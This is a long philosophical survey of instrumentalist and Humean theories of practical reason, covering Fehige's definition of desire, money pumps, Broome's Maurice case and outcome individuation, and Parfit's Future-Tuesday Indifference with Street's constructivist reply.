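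Smith added a further condition, that all possible rational beings would want the same things if their desires were immune to criticism. Without it, he thought, what was desirable would depend on arbitrary facts about the people who desired it. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough, because it could be an accident. Everyone alive might want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, while other possible people might want something else.

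Smith now says he failed to show that fully rational people would agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each bring their beliefs and desires into the best order they can and take account of each other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, wanting whatever produces the best results overall. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, for whom morality consists, roughly, of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We can't say which of them reasoned badly without knowing whose starting points were credible, and we can't settle that by assuming that one of them is right about what is desirable. In his book, Smith had blamed such disagreement on intellectual arrogance or groupthink, but he found no way to identify those faults without assuming which side was right. He now hopes instead to derive moral conclusions from what it is to be an agent.

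Does Smith's standard still count as Humean? The demand for unity can, since it concerns how a person's desires fit together and leaves their content open. A man whose every wish concerned the drinking of solvents might have an admirably unified set. The demand that all rational beings want the same things is another matter. If it held, anyone with different final ends would have gone wrong somewhere, and a critic could tell him so without knowing what he had started from. The case of Shinger and Shcanlon suggests that coherence alone will not get a critic that far. (Instrumentalists also disagree about whether coherence requires consistent preferences, a narrower demand than unity.)

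### Fehige's definition of a desire

Brandt starts with the desires people have and asks how they would change under ideal conditions. Fehige puts the ideal conditions into the definition of a desire. He holds that a person desires something if she would be pleased when she fully represented it, meaning that she had it clearly and vividly in mind. On this view, a plumber mending a tap still cares about his children when he isn't thinking about them, because he would be glad if he thought of them doing well. Someone who would feel nothing on hearing that he will die tomorrow does not care to live.

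Fehige also requires the person to be awake, sober and calm, with no other thoughts to disturb her. If her mood is too low for anything to please her, we ask whether she would be happier representing the thing than representing its opposite. The pleasure must not come only from the thought of what the thing will lead to, because he is defining what it is to want something for its own sake. Unlike Brandt, he does not require her to have extensive information about the rest of the world.

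On this definition, every desire involves pleasure, but people can desire things other than pleasure. A man can enjoy the thought of flowers growing on his grave, though he knows he will never see them. Fehige does argue that everyone desires pleasure among other things. He says a person can imagine a pleasant state properly only by being in it, so imagining it is pleasant and, by his definition, she desires it. The same reasoning should give everyone some aversion to pain, so a man who doesn't mind at all what petrol does to his stomach would not have fully represented it. But it is doubtful that imagining a state properly requires being in it, since people can think quite vividly about a toothache without their teeth hurting.

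Fehige defines desire by feeling because he thinks other definitions make it mysterious how a desire could justify anything. He imagines asking a friend whether it was wise to buy an early Rembrandt. "I had a tendency to" would be a bizarre answer, and so would a report of what caused the purchase, but "I had set my heart on it" makes sense. In keeping with this, he denies that a consideration must be able to move people in order to count as a reason. On his view, rationality is an ideal, and people's failure to meet it doesn't count against it. Williams would disagree, since he relied on the link between reasons and explanation to dismiss the claims of Owen's family.

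On this theory, a person acts rationally when she does what she believes will best fulfil her desires, and sometimes that means changing them. A smoker has a good reason to get rid of his desire for cigarettes if it frustrates his other desires, and an unhappy lover has a reason to fall out of love. Fehige quotes with approval the Stoic Epictetus's advice to want things to happen as they do happen. He sees little danger that people will then change their ends too lightly, because new ends need new skills and friends, and repeated changes wear out a person's enthusiasm. But nobody has a reason to change her desires so completely that she would no longer be the same person.

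Fehige knows of no other reason for changing a final end. He concludes that someone who wants a saucer of mud or wants to drink paint should first consider her other desires, such as her desire to survive or not to be stared at. If nothing else she cares about is at stake, and full representation does not put her off, she should go ahead.

### Whether the definition answers the hard cases

Critics of desire-based theories look for desires that a person has reason to change even though changing them would not get her more of what she wants. Fehige goes through the likely candidates and thinks that none is a real counterexample.

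Poor imagination is the easiest case for Fehige to handle. Suppose that a man pursues fame for ten years, then pictures a famous person's life clearly and finds that it doesn't appeal to him. Williams would say that the man has lost a desire. Fehige says that he never had it, and has now discovered what his ends are. Fehige asks in what sense anyone can have desired a thing if simply grasping what it was would end the desire. The obvious answer is that the man worked for fame, hoped for it and envied the people who had it. Fehige can call fame a pseudo-end, but anyone who means by a final end whatever people in fact pursue for its own sake will say that reflection has corrected one of the man's final ends.

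Fehige anticipates the objection that he has hidden rationality in the definition of an end, and replies that full representation detects desires rather than shaping them. His stronger point is that the same full representation may leave one person interested and another not, without either being irrational. However we describe the man who wanted fame, his own response decides the matter. The theory includes no standard for whether that response is right, so this part of it is instrumentalist in substance.

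Manipulated desires are harder for Fehige to handle. He asks how the person would feel if nobody had interfered unduly, which works well for a drug that wears off. It is harder to apply to a woman whose parents raised her in a cult to want nothing except to serve its leader. Even in a cool hour, sober and wide awake, she is delighted by the prospect. To discount her delight, Fehige has to call her upbringing undue interference. Yet every upbringing shapes what people enjoy, so he needs some way to tell the bad ones from the rest. If a bad upbringing is one that teaches people to want things not worth wanting, he is relying on his opponents' standard. He writes that once we can describe a troublesome case, we can exclude it from the concept. That may be true, but we would then be excluding it only because of a judgment we had already reached on other grounds.

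Fehige treats dreary circumstances differently. Suppose a girl grows up where nobody sends girls to school, and she learns not to want an education. Fehige answers that she has a reason to want one only if the new desire would make her better off, and that being better off is itself a matter of fulfilled desires. This answer works in many cases. If she would love learning, her existing desire for pleasure already gives her a reason to try it. But she may be content with the little she wants, and larger ambitions might disappoint her more often. Epictetus would then advise her to stay as she is. Many people will still think she is missing something. Fehige has to deny this, on the basis of his theory of welfare.

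### The argument from welfare

That theory is also the basis of his main argument for tying rationality to desire. Fehige observes that sunshine does a person no good if she is indifferent to it and to everything that comes with it. So welfare must include some response on her part. Pleasure is an obvious candidate, but he doubts that it is the only one. If people had firmly refused to be connected to a machine that gave constant pleasure, we would do them no favour by connecting them to it for life while they slept. He also imagines a writer who spends her last painful months finishing a book that she wants people to read after her death. As soon as she dies, someone throws the typescript away. Fehige thinks that this harms her, although she feels nothing.

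He concludes that welfare includes both pleasure and getting what one wants. Since everyone wants pleasure, he simplifies this to the claim that welfare consists in the fulfilment of desires. He then adds a premise that most people would accept, that people are irrational if they don't do what they believe is best for them. It follows that it is rational for people to do what they believe will best fulfil their desires.

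The example of sunshine doesn't fully support his view. It suggests that a thing can benefit a person only if she responds to it, but it leaves open whether her response is enough. Perhaps a life goes well when someone enjoys things that are worth enjoying. That view also requires her to respond to them, but it implies that she can be wrong about what to want.

It is also unclear whether fulfilling a desire always benefits the person who has it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting her to recover. She does recover, long after he has forgotten her. It seems odd to say that her recovery has made his life go better. Fehige might answer that Parfit did not live for the stranger the way the writer lived for her book, but that answer suggests that only some fulfilled desires count towards welfare.

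Fehige's premise that people should do what they believe is best for them raises a further difficulty. Someone who knowingly accepts a painful death to save several other people appears to give up her own good for theirs. On Fehige's theory, if saving them is what she most wants, dying is best for her. He presents this as an advantage because it lets him avoid egoism, since a philanthropist who follows her heart is hardly selfish. But the premise sounded plausible when "best for them" had its ordinary meaning. In Fehige's sense, it means only that people should do what they believe will fulfil their desires, which is what he set out to prove.

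### Whether instrumentalism wins by default

Some instrumentalists may feel that they don't need a proof of their view. Fehige describes a man who wants to be rid of his toothache, knows that only aspirin will help and has nothing against taking it, but does not think it advisable to take one. We would suspect that something more serious than a toothache was wrong with him. If an aspirin would serve none of another man's desires, past, present or future, it is hard to know what to tell him when he asks why he should take one.

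More generally, Robert Nozick observed in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that every theory of rationality can take it for granted that people should choose effective means to their ends, and that the instrumental theory alone seems to need no justification. Anyone who thinks rationality includes something more has to argue for it. Williams similarly places the burden of proof on those who believe in external reasons.

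Instrumentalism claims both that rationality requires effective means and that it never condemns a final end, but only the first claim is common ground. Everyone also agrees that people should avoid contradicting themselves, yet nobody infers that a consistent conspiracy theorist believes as he should. To show that rationality requires nothing beyond effective means, an instrumentalist has to argue against the other proposed requirements one by one, or give some general reason to think that there can't be any. Nozick recognised this. He left open whether instrumental rationality was all of rationality, and went on to propose further conditions for preferences to meet.

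Instrumentalists and value-based theorists agree on less than it seems. Value-based theorists accept that the madman who intends a nuclear war must either intend to press the button or give up his end, but they do not accept that wanting the war gives him any reason to press it. An instrumentalist who says, as Fehige does, that every genuine desire counts in favour of acting on it therefore goes beyond what all sides accept. On the sceptical reading of Hume, even the requirement to intend the means or give up the end needs defending. If an instrumentalist replies that this requirement is obvious, her opponents can say it is equally obvious that there is no reason to drink petrol.

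Instrumentalists have a more respectable argument from economy. Smith holds, against Parfit, that we can explain a reason for a belief in other terms, roughly as evidence that the belief is true. He thinks we should then either explain reasons for desires in a related way or conclude, with Hume, that there are no reasons for final ends. Either way, we could do without Parfit's unexplained relation of counting in favour. Economy matters, but a theory also has to fit the cases, and Smith himself grants that we may well always have a reason to want to avoid agony.

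Parfit holds that the most important practical reasons are reasons to have the desires we act on, and that desire-based theories cannot allow for them. Fehige compares reports of such reasons to UFO sightings. He expects to explain them all away, but agrees that each should be examined.

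## Whether consistent preferences can be required without judging any end

Instrumentalists who want to criticise how a person's desires fit together need to say what counts as fitting. The most exact answer comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and is stated in terms of preferences, which are always for one thing over another. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls someone a moderate Humean if she holds that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations of preferences are. An extreme Humean holds that no combination is irrational either.

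On Broome's account, moderate Humeans accept two kinds of limit on preferences. The first concerns means. If you care only about the results of two acts, it is irrational to prefer the act whose result you like less. The second is consistency, and its best-known requirement is transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the example of John, who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli, and so must prefer tiramisu to cannoli. John could instead put the cannoli first, or prefer a glass of petrol to all three desserts, as long as his preferences formed a consistent order.

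Transitivity is one of several such axioms. Another is independence, which Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* states roughly as the requirement that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C on the same terms. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, one can prove that there are numbers, called utilities, that are higher for the things she prefers, and that she always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't have such numbers, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. The numbers measure only what the person prefers, so an instrumentalist can seemingly use this standard without judging anyone's ends.

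### The money pump

Many philosophers find it obvious that preferences should be transitive, and some think it is a matter of logic, but the argument that best suits an instrumentalist is the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers gin to whisky, whisky to rum and rum to gin, and would pay a dollar for each improvement. Starting with a bottle of rum, she pays a dollar to swap it for whisky, another to swap the whisky for gin, and a third to swap the gin for rum. She ends up with the rum she started with and three dollars less.

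She would presumably rather have the rum and the three dollars than the rum alone, so acting on her preferences has left her worse off by her own standards. The argument shows this without criticising her taste in drink, but it assumes that she makes the trades. If she foresees the loss, she may refuse one of them. An extreme Humean can also say that her preferences are expensive but not irrational.

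Hubin (2001) raises a different problem in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*. He imagines a spa with a Jacuzzi, a sauna and a swimming pool, each costing a dollar per entry. Arnold, tired after work, pays to sit in the Jacuzzi. He then pays to use the sauna, to work out in the pool and, tired again, to go back to the Jacuzzi. Since his first soak he has spent three dollars and returned to the same tub, but nobody would call him a money pump.

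Outwardly, Arnold and the woman with the rum have done the same thing. We think Arnold sensible because we can easily see that he wants to soak, exercise and then soak again, and we think the woman irrational because we assume that no similar desire explains what she did. But she may like owning each bottle for a while, in which case she spent her three dollars as well as he spent his.

Hubin uses the example against the doctrine of revealed preference, on which a person's preferences are just her choices or her dispositions to choose. If that were right, we could never call anyone's preferences inconsistent, since any series of choices fits some consistent set of preferences. He concludes that an instrumentalist should reject the doctrine and keep her theory of rationality. That seems right, but she then can't apply the axioms until she knows which things the person regards as different.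 Arnold would be inconsistent if he regarded a soak after exercise as the same thing as a soak before it.

### Maurice stays at home

Arnold's wants change over the evening. Broome's best-known example is of a man who has all his puzzling preferences at once. As Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells it, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he would go mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured rather than cowardly.) If H stands for home, R for Rome, M for mountaineering and ≻ for "he prefers this to", his preferences are:

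H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

This is a cycle, yet Maurice seems to make sense. The usual defence is that "staying at home" lumps together two outcomes that he cares about differently. Let H(R) be staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and H(M) be staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences are then:

H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M)

The cycle disappears because the outcomes at the top and bottom are now different. Most of us do something like this. Mamou borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her preferences are consistent once we count "taking the big apple and leaving my friend the small one" as a separate outcome.

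However, the same redescription can make anyone's preferences consistent. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because his feelings about a share depend on which other share is the alternative. He seems clearly irrational, yet his cycle disappears, as Maurice's did, if he distinguishes Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault from Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Volkswagen.

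It is easy to see why this must always work. Suppose that we label every outcome with the alternative to it, and that someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Her preferences are now:

A(B) ≻ B(A)

B(C) ≻ C(B)

C(A) ≻ A(C)

Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, as "A over B" and "B over C" share B. Her three preferences have no outcome in common, so they do not violate transitivity, and neither would the opposite choice in any of the three cases. If people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

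Transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences. He prefers H(R) to R and R to M, so he ought to prefer H(R) to M. But he can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is the alternative, staying at home is H(M). *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome 1999) defines a person as preferring one thing to another if she would choose it, given a choice between them. It is hard to see what preferring H(R) to M could be on that definition. The remaining constraints therefore apply only to what Broome calls non-practical preferences, which Maurice could never act on.

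### Broome's two remedies

Broome thinks we have to limit the splitting, and he offers two ways. His principle of individuation counts two outcomes as separate when some difference between them "makes it rational to have a preference", and as one otherwise. His rational requirement of indifference lets people split outcomes as they please, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes with no such difference.

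Suppose that having turned down the mountains makes no difference that could justify a preference. By the principle of individuation, H(R) and H(M) are then a single outcome, so Maurice's preferences really are cyclical. By the requirement of indifference, they are two outcomes, but he must like them equally. He prefers H(R) to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so he must also prefer H(M) to mountaineering. He doesn't, so he is irrational on either principle. But Broome holds that if staying at home really would be cowardly, this affects how good it is. Maurice's preferences are then in order, because he has what Broome calls a justifier for the distinction, which Herb presumably lacks.

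A moderate Humean can't easily accept either remedy. The requirement of indifference implies that, without a justifier, it is irrational to prefer H(R) to H(M), whatever else one prefers. This makes a single preference irrational because of what it is a preference for. The principle of individuation relies on the same kind of judgement, because although it seems to be only a rule for counting outcomes, nobody can apply it without first deciding which preferences it is rational to have. If the moderate Humean rejects both and has no other way to limit splitting, her axioms permit every pattern of choice, just as the extreme Humean does. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

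If this result holds, it threatens the idea that a critic can check whether someone's preferences are consistent without judging whether they are sensible. Saying that Herb's preferences conflict would involve saying that he should not care which shares are side by side.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that "makes it rational to have a preference" can mean two things. It can mean that the preference coheres with the person's other attitudes, as the guest's choice of the small apple coheres with her wish to be polite. It can also mean that those attitudes are themselves justified, which would require asking whether politeness is called for among friends. Only the second meaning requires judging ends, so a Humean could accept Broome's principle in the first sense. But Herb's preference for Fiat-next-to-Renault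 coheres with his odd feelings about pairs of shares, so the principle in that sense may not rule it out.

Broome's own version has difficulties too. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we would have to know whether it makes staying at home worse, and Filipović thinks we can't settle that without already knowing whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two outcomes as different. If feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a rejected alternative. A value-based theorist may reply that we should expect hard cases and that Herb isn't one of them, but she still needs some account of which feelings count.

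### Asking Maurice

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, finds Humeanism very attractive and tries to save the moderate version. He suggests, in a passage Mamou quotes, asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice says yes, he has two outcomes in mind and his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care about what he would be turning down, he is irrational.

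On this answer, if cowardice is all that puts Maurice off staying at home, he should be able to imagine staying at home without it, and should find that he likes this better than mountaineering. That is, he should prefer H(R) to M, as transitivity requires. He can't act on this preference, so no choice will reveal it, but Dreier thinks that people can discover such preferences through imagination.

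This deals with a gap in Broome's argument. Splitting shows that a consistent person could make any given pattern of choices, but not that everyone who makes those choices is consistent. Similarly, Arnold's good sense doesn't show that the woman with the rum has a reason for her trades. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, can still criticise the person who has no relevant concern.

Some real people have preferences that she can criticise. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will probably kill 600 people. People usually prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, they usually prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will to the certainty that 400 will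 die. We can call these preferences inconsistent only if people don't care whether a description mentions saving or dying. Dreier's question seems to settle that, since most of them would presumably say that they care about the lives and not the wording. If so, their preferences are inconsistent by their own standards, and we can say this without judging how much they should value lives.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test can give the wrong result. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home because she loves skiing, and would rather go to Rome than the mountains because she loves the city. But she would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's, yet she does not prefer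 H(R) to M, because she would rather ski.

This shows only that the test has to concern the right outcome. Mauricette cares about what she could have done instead of going to Rome, so we should distinguish Rome when she could have gone to the mountains, R(M), from Rome when she could have stayed at home, R(H). Her order is then R(M) ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R(H), and we should ask whether she prefers R(M) to staying at home. Mamou anticipates such a reply and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary preferences before they could claim to be rational. They might, but Dreier can treat these preferences as what makes someone consistent without requiring her to check them all before choosing a holiday.

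Asking is also less reliable when the choice is complicated. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a pair of choices devised by the French economist Allais. In the first, you choose between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, you choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first choice and try for the 500 million in the second. But no assignment of utilities to the sums gives both of these options the higher expected utility.

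Some philosophers defend the chooser by counting "nothing, and regretting the sure fortune I turned down" as a separate outcome. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that asking her would reveal whether she sees it that way. She may well say that she would have regretted the gamble, but this doesn't establish that she had that outcome in mind. The defence also usually leaves out that someone prone to regret should regret taking the safe 100 million when the draw would have brought her 500 million.

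Filipović argues that Herb, the remaining case, would pass Dreier's test because he really does like Fiat better when Renault is next to it, and that a test he can pass is too weak. But Herb's only objective was supposed to be a higher return. If he believes that a Fiat share will earn the same whatever is listed beside it, his preferences violate the requirement about means, which moderate Humeans accept anyway, so they can criticise him without judging any end. If instead he cares about the pairings for their own sake, a higher return was never his only objective, and moderate Humeans cannot criticise him. They will find this no harder to accept than what they already say about the man who knowingly wants petrol.

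### Who decides what the outcomes are

Mamou's own reply is that Broome expects decision theory to settle something outside its scope. Before anyone can apply the axioms, someone has to describe the choice, and the description should include everything the person cares about. Textbook problems about betting money on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn assume that you care about the money and get no pleasure from the colour. Maurice can't claim both that R, M and H are all that matter to him and that R, M, H(R) and H(M) are. He is irrational if the shorter list is complete, but not if the longer one is. On this view, moderate Humeanism is a claim about which preferences are acceptable once the choice has been correctly described, and it neither allows nor forbids any way of arriving at that description.

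This explains why Maurice can't excuse every inconsistency by splitting outcomes, since he isn't free to switch descriptions whenever he is in trouble. It also explains why it was a mistake to treat the cycle and its repair as two views of one man. But it postpones the question, because Mamou leaves the choice of admissible descriptions to a separate theory and concedes that an argument against Humeanism might succeed there. Filipović argues that if this theory allows every distinction a person cares about, someone who cares about pairings of shares can have his four outcomes, and that if it excludes some of those distinctions, it needs grounds other than consistency for doing so.

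A Humean will presumably defer to the person, and then Mamou's reply comes to much the same thing as Dreier's.

Filipović prefers to stop splitting outcomes. He suggests that we accept Maurice's preferences as both cyclical and rational, and conclude that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not others. This has the advantage of respecting Maurice's own description of his preferences without giving up transitivity everywhere. But a moderate Humean would have to explain why transitivity is required in investment, for instance. If she says that investors normally want only money, she must again ask what the person cares about. If she says that it would be silly for an investor to care about anything else, she is judging ends.

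The Humean does best to let people's own concerns determine which outcomes count as different, and to accept that transitivity will then forbid little. She can still use it to criticize people who make a mistake, or who want only money and lose sight of that aim. But she can't use it to criticize someone for sincerely caring about a difference that seems to the rest of us not to matter, such as the day of the week on which a pain occurs.

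## Parfit's case of indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a hedonist, here meaning a man who cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his future experiences will be. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will come on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. For example, he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

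Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday Indifference, and he rules out false beliefs that might explain it. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and agrees that he will be the one undergoing it. He doesn't believe that Tuesdays are special, and he knows that they belong to a conventional calendar and get their name from a false religion. Hume would therefore find no false belief to correct and would have to say that the man's indifference is not contrary to reason, but Parfit thinks it plainly is.

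Parfit thinks people's reasons for wanting a thing come from what makes it worth wanting, as when someone reads a book because it is witty. He thinks it is irrational to want a thing if nothing about it is worth wanting, and more irrational if it is also worth avoiding.

Parfit applies this generously. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who, for no reason, wanted there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He also exempts the likes and dislikes involved in bodily pleasure and pain. Some people love cold showers, and some can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. None of them is making a mistake. The closest he comes to a real example of an irrational desire is the urge to jump that some people feel at the edge of a precipice, provided that they want neither to die nor to soar through the air.

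Parfit thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible when people choose between possible pains. Even then, someone may sensibly choose the worse pain as a penance or to toughen himself. The man with Future-Tuesday Indifference has no such reason. He prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.

### An arbitrary line

Parfit argues that the man's concern draws an arbitrary line. A pain just before midnight and a pain just after it may differ only in when they occur, yet the man treats this difference as deciding whether agony matters.

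Two other imaginary people do something similar. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. For him, three weeks of pain thirteen months from now count as one and a half, so he prefers them to two weeks of pain eleven months from now. The other has what Parfit calls Within-a-Mile Altruism. He cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and little about anyone further off. After a flood he gives generously to people within the mile, but he won't help people a mile and a quarter away. He refuses because he cares less about them, not because he has adopted the mile as a policy to limit his giving.

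The remark about policy matters because sensible people often draw arbitrary lines. A food bank with only one van has to limit how far it delivers, and a mile may be as good a limit as any. But the people who run it use the limit only as a means of feeding the hungry, whereas the altruist's limit is part of what he wants for its own sake.

This complaint relies on more than the formal requirement that people treat like cases alike. An instrumentalist could accept that requirement, much as Smith asked for a unified set of desires. But pains on Tuesday and Wednesday are alike only if the day doesn't count as a difference, and to this man it does. The same problem arose for Maurice, and Broome answered that something has to justify the distinction. Anyone who says that the day of the week cannot justify a preference is judging the preference by its content, which instrumentalists say reason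 can't do.

Another difficulty is that the man can remove the arbitrary line either by starting to care about pain on Tuesdays or by ceasing to care about pain on the other six days. If he became indifferent to all his future pain, he would no longer discriminate between days, yet most of us would think he had got worse. A similar difficulty arises with the altruist. Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational, so it seems that the altruist could escape the charge of irrationality by no longer caring about his neighbours.

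Parfit could accept this, since he thinks that people can have faults other than irrationality. But it suggests that what bothers us about the man is mainly that he sees no reason to avoid agony on a future Tuesday, rather than that he draws an arbitrary line. If agony is worth avoiding whenever it comes, he is overlooking a reason, and the day of the week only determines when he overlooks it. An instrumentalist denies that he has any such reason. She can also ask what reason the rest of us have for caring about pain on all seven days. "Because it will hurt" seems a good answer to me and to nearly everyone, but she will say that it is good only because we mind being hurt. The complaint about arbitrariness therefore won't persuade her unless she already accepts a value-based theory, at least about pain.

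### A man who changes at midnight

The trait is arbitrary, and it may also leave the man worse off. On Parfit's description, his attitude changes when Tuesday begins, and someone who knows this can take advantage of him.

Suppose that he is due to have an operation on Wednesday that will cause 1 unit of pain, and that he could have it on Tuesday instead, with 10 units. We can measure fees in the same units, so that paying a fee of 1 is as bad for him as 1 unit of pain on an ordinary day. On Sunday the Tuesday pain counts for nothing with him, so he pays 0.5 to move the operation to Tuesday and thinks that he has done well. On Tuesday morning he has 10 units of pain ahead of him that afternoon, and now he minds. He gladly pays 5 to move the operation back to Wednesday, because a fee of 5 and a pain of 1 are better than a pain of 10. His costs are:

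If he had kept Wednesday: 1

After both trades: 0.5 + 5 + 1 = 6.5

He ends up with the operation he started with and is 5.5 units worse off. By his standards on both Sunday and Tuesday, he would have done better to keep the Wednesday appointment. An instrumentalist can therefore point out the loss without saying how much anyone ought to care about pain on a Tuesday. A clinic that repeated the trick every week could take 286 units from him in a year.

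The woman in the money pump had circular preferences at a single moment. The man's preferences are consistent on each day, but they change between Sunday and Tuesday. People often lose money when their preferences change, for example by buying a gym membership in January and then losing interest in exercise, and we don't usually call them irrational for it.

Foresight also protects him. If he knows on Sunday what he will do on Tuesday, he can see that the first trade will leave him 6.5 worse off, and he will decline it. He loses only when he is wrong about his own future behaviour, which is an ordinary false belief of the kind Hume allowed critics to correct.

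But foresight can also hurt him. On Sunday he could pay 0.5 for the Tuesday appointment and another 0.4 to make it irrevocable. By his Sunday reckoning, this costs him 0.9 instead of 1. On Tuesday he then suffers 10 units of pain that he would now pay a great deal to escape, but he can't cancel the appointment.

Sharon Street discusses a man like this in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In a blog post replying to her, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell reports her as saying that the stages of the man's life are in effect at war. The earlier stages plot to make the Tuesday stage suffer so that they or later stages avoid some lesser pain, and the Tuesday stage tries to undo the plot. Chappell adds that it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body every Tuesday. Our unease may then be partly moral, because the man on Sunday is arranging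 agony for someone who will object to it.

An instrumentalist could add a rule that people must give weight now to their later desires. She could then call the man irrational on Sunday for ignoring what he will want on Tuesday. Although the rule doesn't mention pain or Tuesdays, it is still a requirement about what people want, because it requires them to take an interest in their own future. A person can break it even if all his present attitudes fit together, just by not caring whether his later desires are satisfied.

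### The same indifference all week

These complications disappear if the man's attitude never changes. Suppose that he is indifferent to Tuesday pain beforehand, that he is still indifferent on Tuesday while it hurts, and that on Wednesday he has no regrets. We can then write down how he ranks any schedule of pains. If p(d) is the amount of pain on day d, and w(d) is how much that day counts with him, the value he gives to a schedule is

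U = −Σ w(d) × p(d)

where the sum runs over all the days of his future, and w(d) is 0 for Tuesdays and 1 for every other day. He prefers whichever schedule has the higher value of U. An operation with 10 units of pain on Tuesday scores 0, and one with 1 unit on Wednesday scores −1, so he chooses Tuesday.

The formula shows that his preferences are consistent. It gives every schedule exactly one number, so his preferences can't be circular. If he also ranks gambles by their average value of U, he satisfies the other axioms too.

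No one can profit by waiting until Tuesday to make him an offer either, since his weights are the same on every day he uses them. After he pays 0.5 on Sunday for the Tuesday appointment, his total is −0.5. Paying 5 to move the operation back to Wednesday would lower it to −6.5, so he refuses and loses no more money, though he will have a terrible afternoon.

An ordinary person who cared equally about every day would have the same formula, but with a weight of 1 on Tuesdays too. Both sets of weights pass every test of consistency. One could describe Within-a-Mile Altruism in the same way, by giving weights to distances instead of days. So if something is wrong with the steady man, a moderate Humean can't find it by looking for conflicts among his preferences.

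Street thinks that there may be nothing wrong with the man in Parfit's case. As Chappell describes her argument, he looks much less irrational once we imagine him in vivid detail. She calls him Indy and supposes that he has an unusual constitution, perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history. At regular intervals, which happen to coincide with Tuesdays, he becomes detached from pain. He still feels it but is untroubled, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly on hot coals. He is indifferent to such a day before and after it for the same reason, so when he books his operation for a Tuesday, he is choosing a day when he won't mind the pain.

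This defence rests on Street's constructivism about reasons, which Selim Berker explains in a seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013). On this view, a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and she can get there only by plane. By her own standards she has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't noticed that it is the only way. When two of her judgments conflict, the deeper one prevails. Street measures depth by how strongly she holds a judgment and how central it is to the rest of what she values. If a woman with a fatal peanut allergy thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chilli, unaware that it contains peanuts, she is mistaken, because she has a deeper commitment to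 a long and healthy life.

Street can therefore object to anyone we are likely to meet who says he no longer cares about pain on Tuesdays. His new rule would conflict with his conviction that his suffering matters, and because that conviction is connected with nearly everything else he does, it would outweigh the rule. But Indy's indifference is as deep as our dislike of pain. If it conflicts with nothing else he values, then on Street's theory he has no reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays.

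In *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, the philosophy blogger exapologist (2013) prefers a less personal version, on which reasons depend on the basic evaluations that natural selection has given to a species. We have those evaluations rather than others because that is how we are made. On this version, it seems to matter whether Indy is an unusual human being or a normal member of a species that is indifferent to Tuesday pain. If he is a lone exception among humans, he might have a reason he can't appreciate to avoid Tuesday pain, though exapologist allows that human beings vary too.

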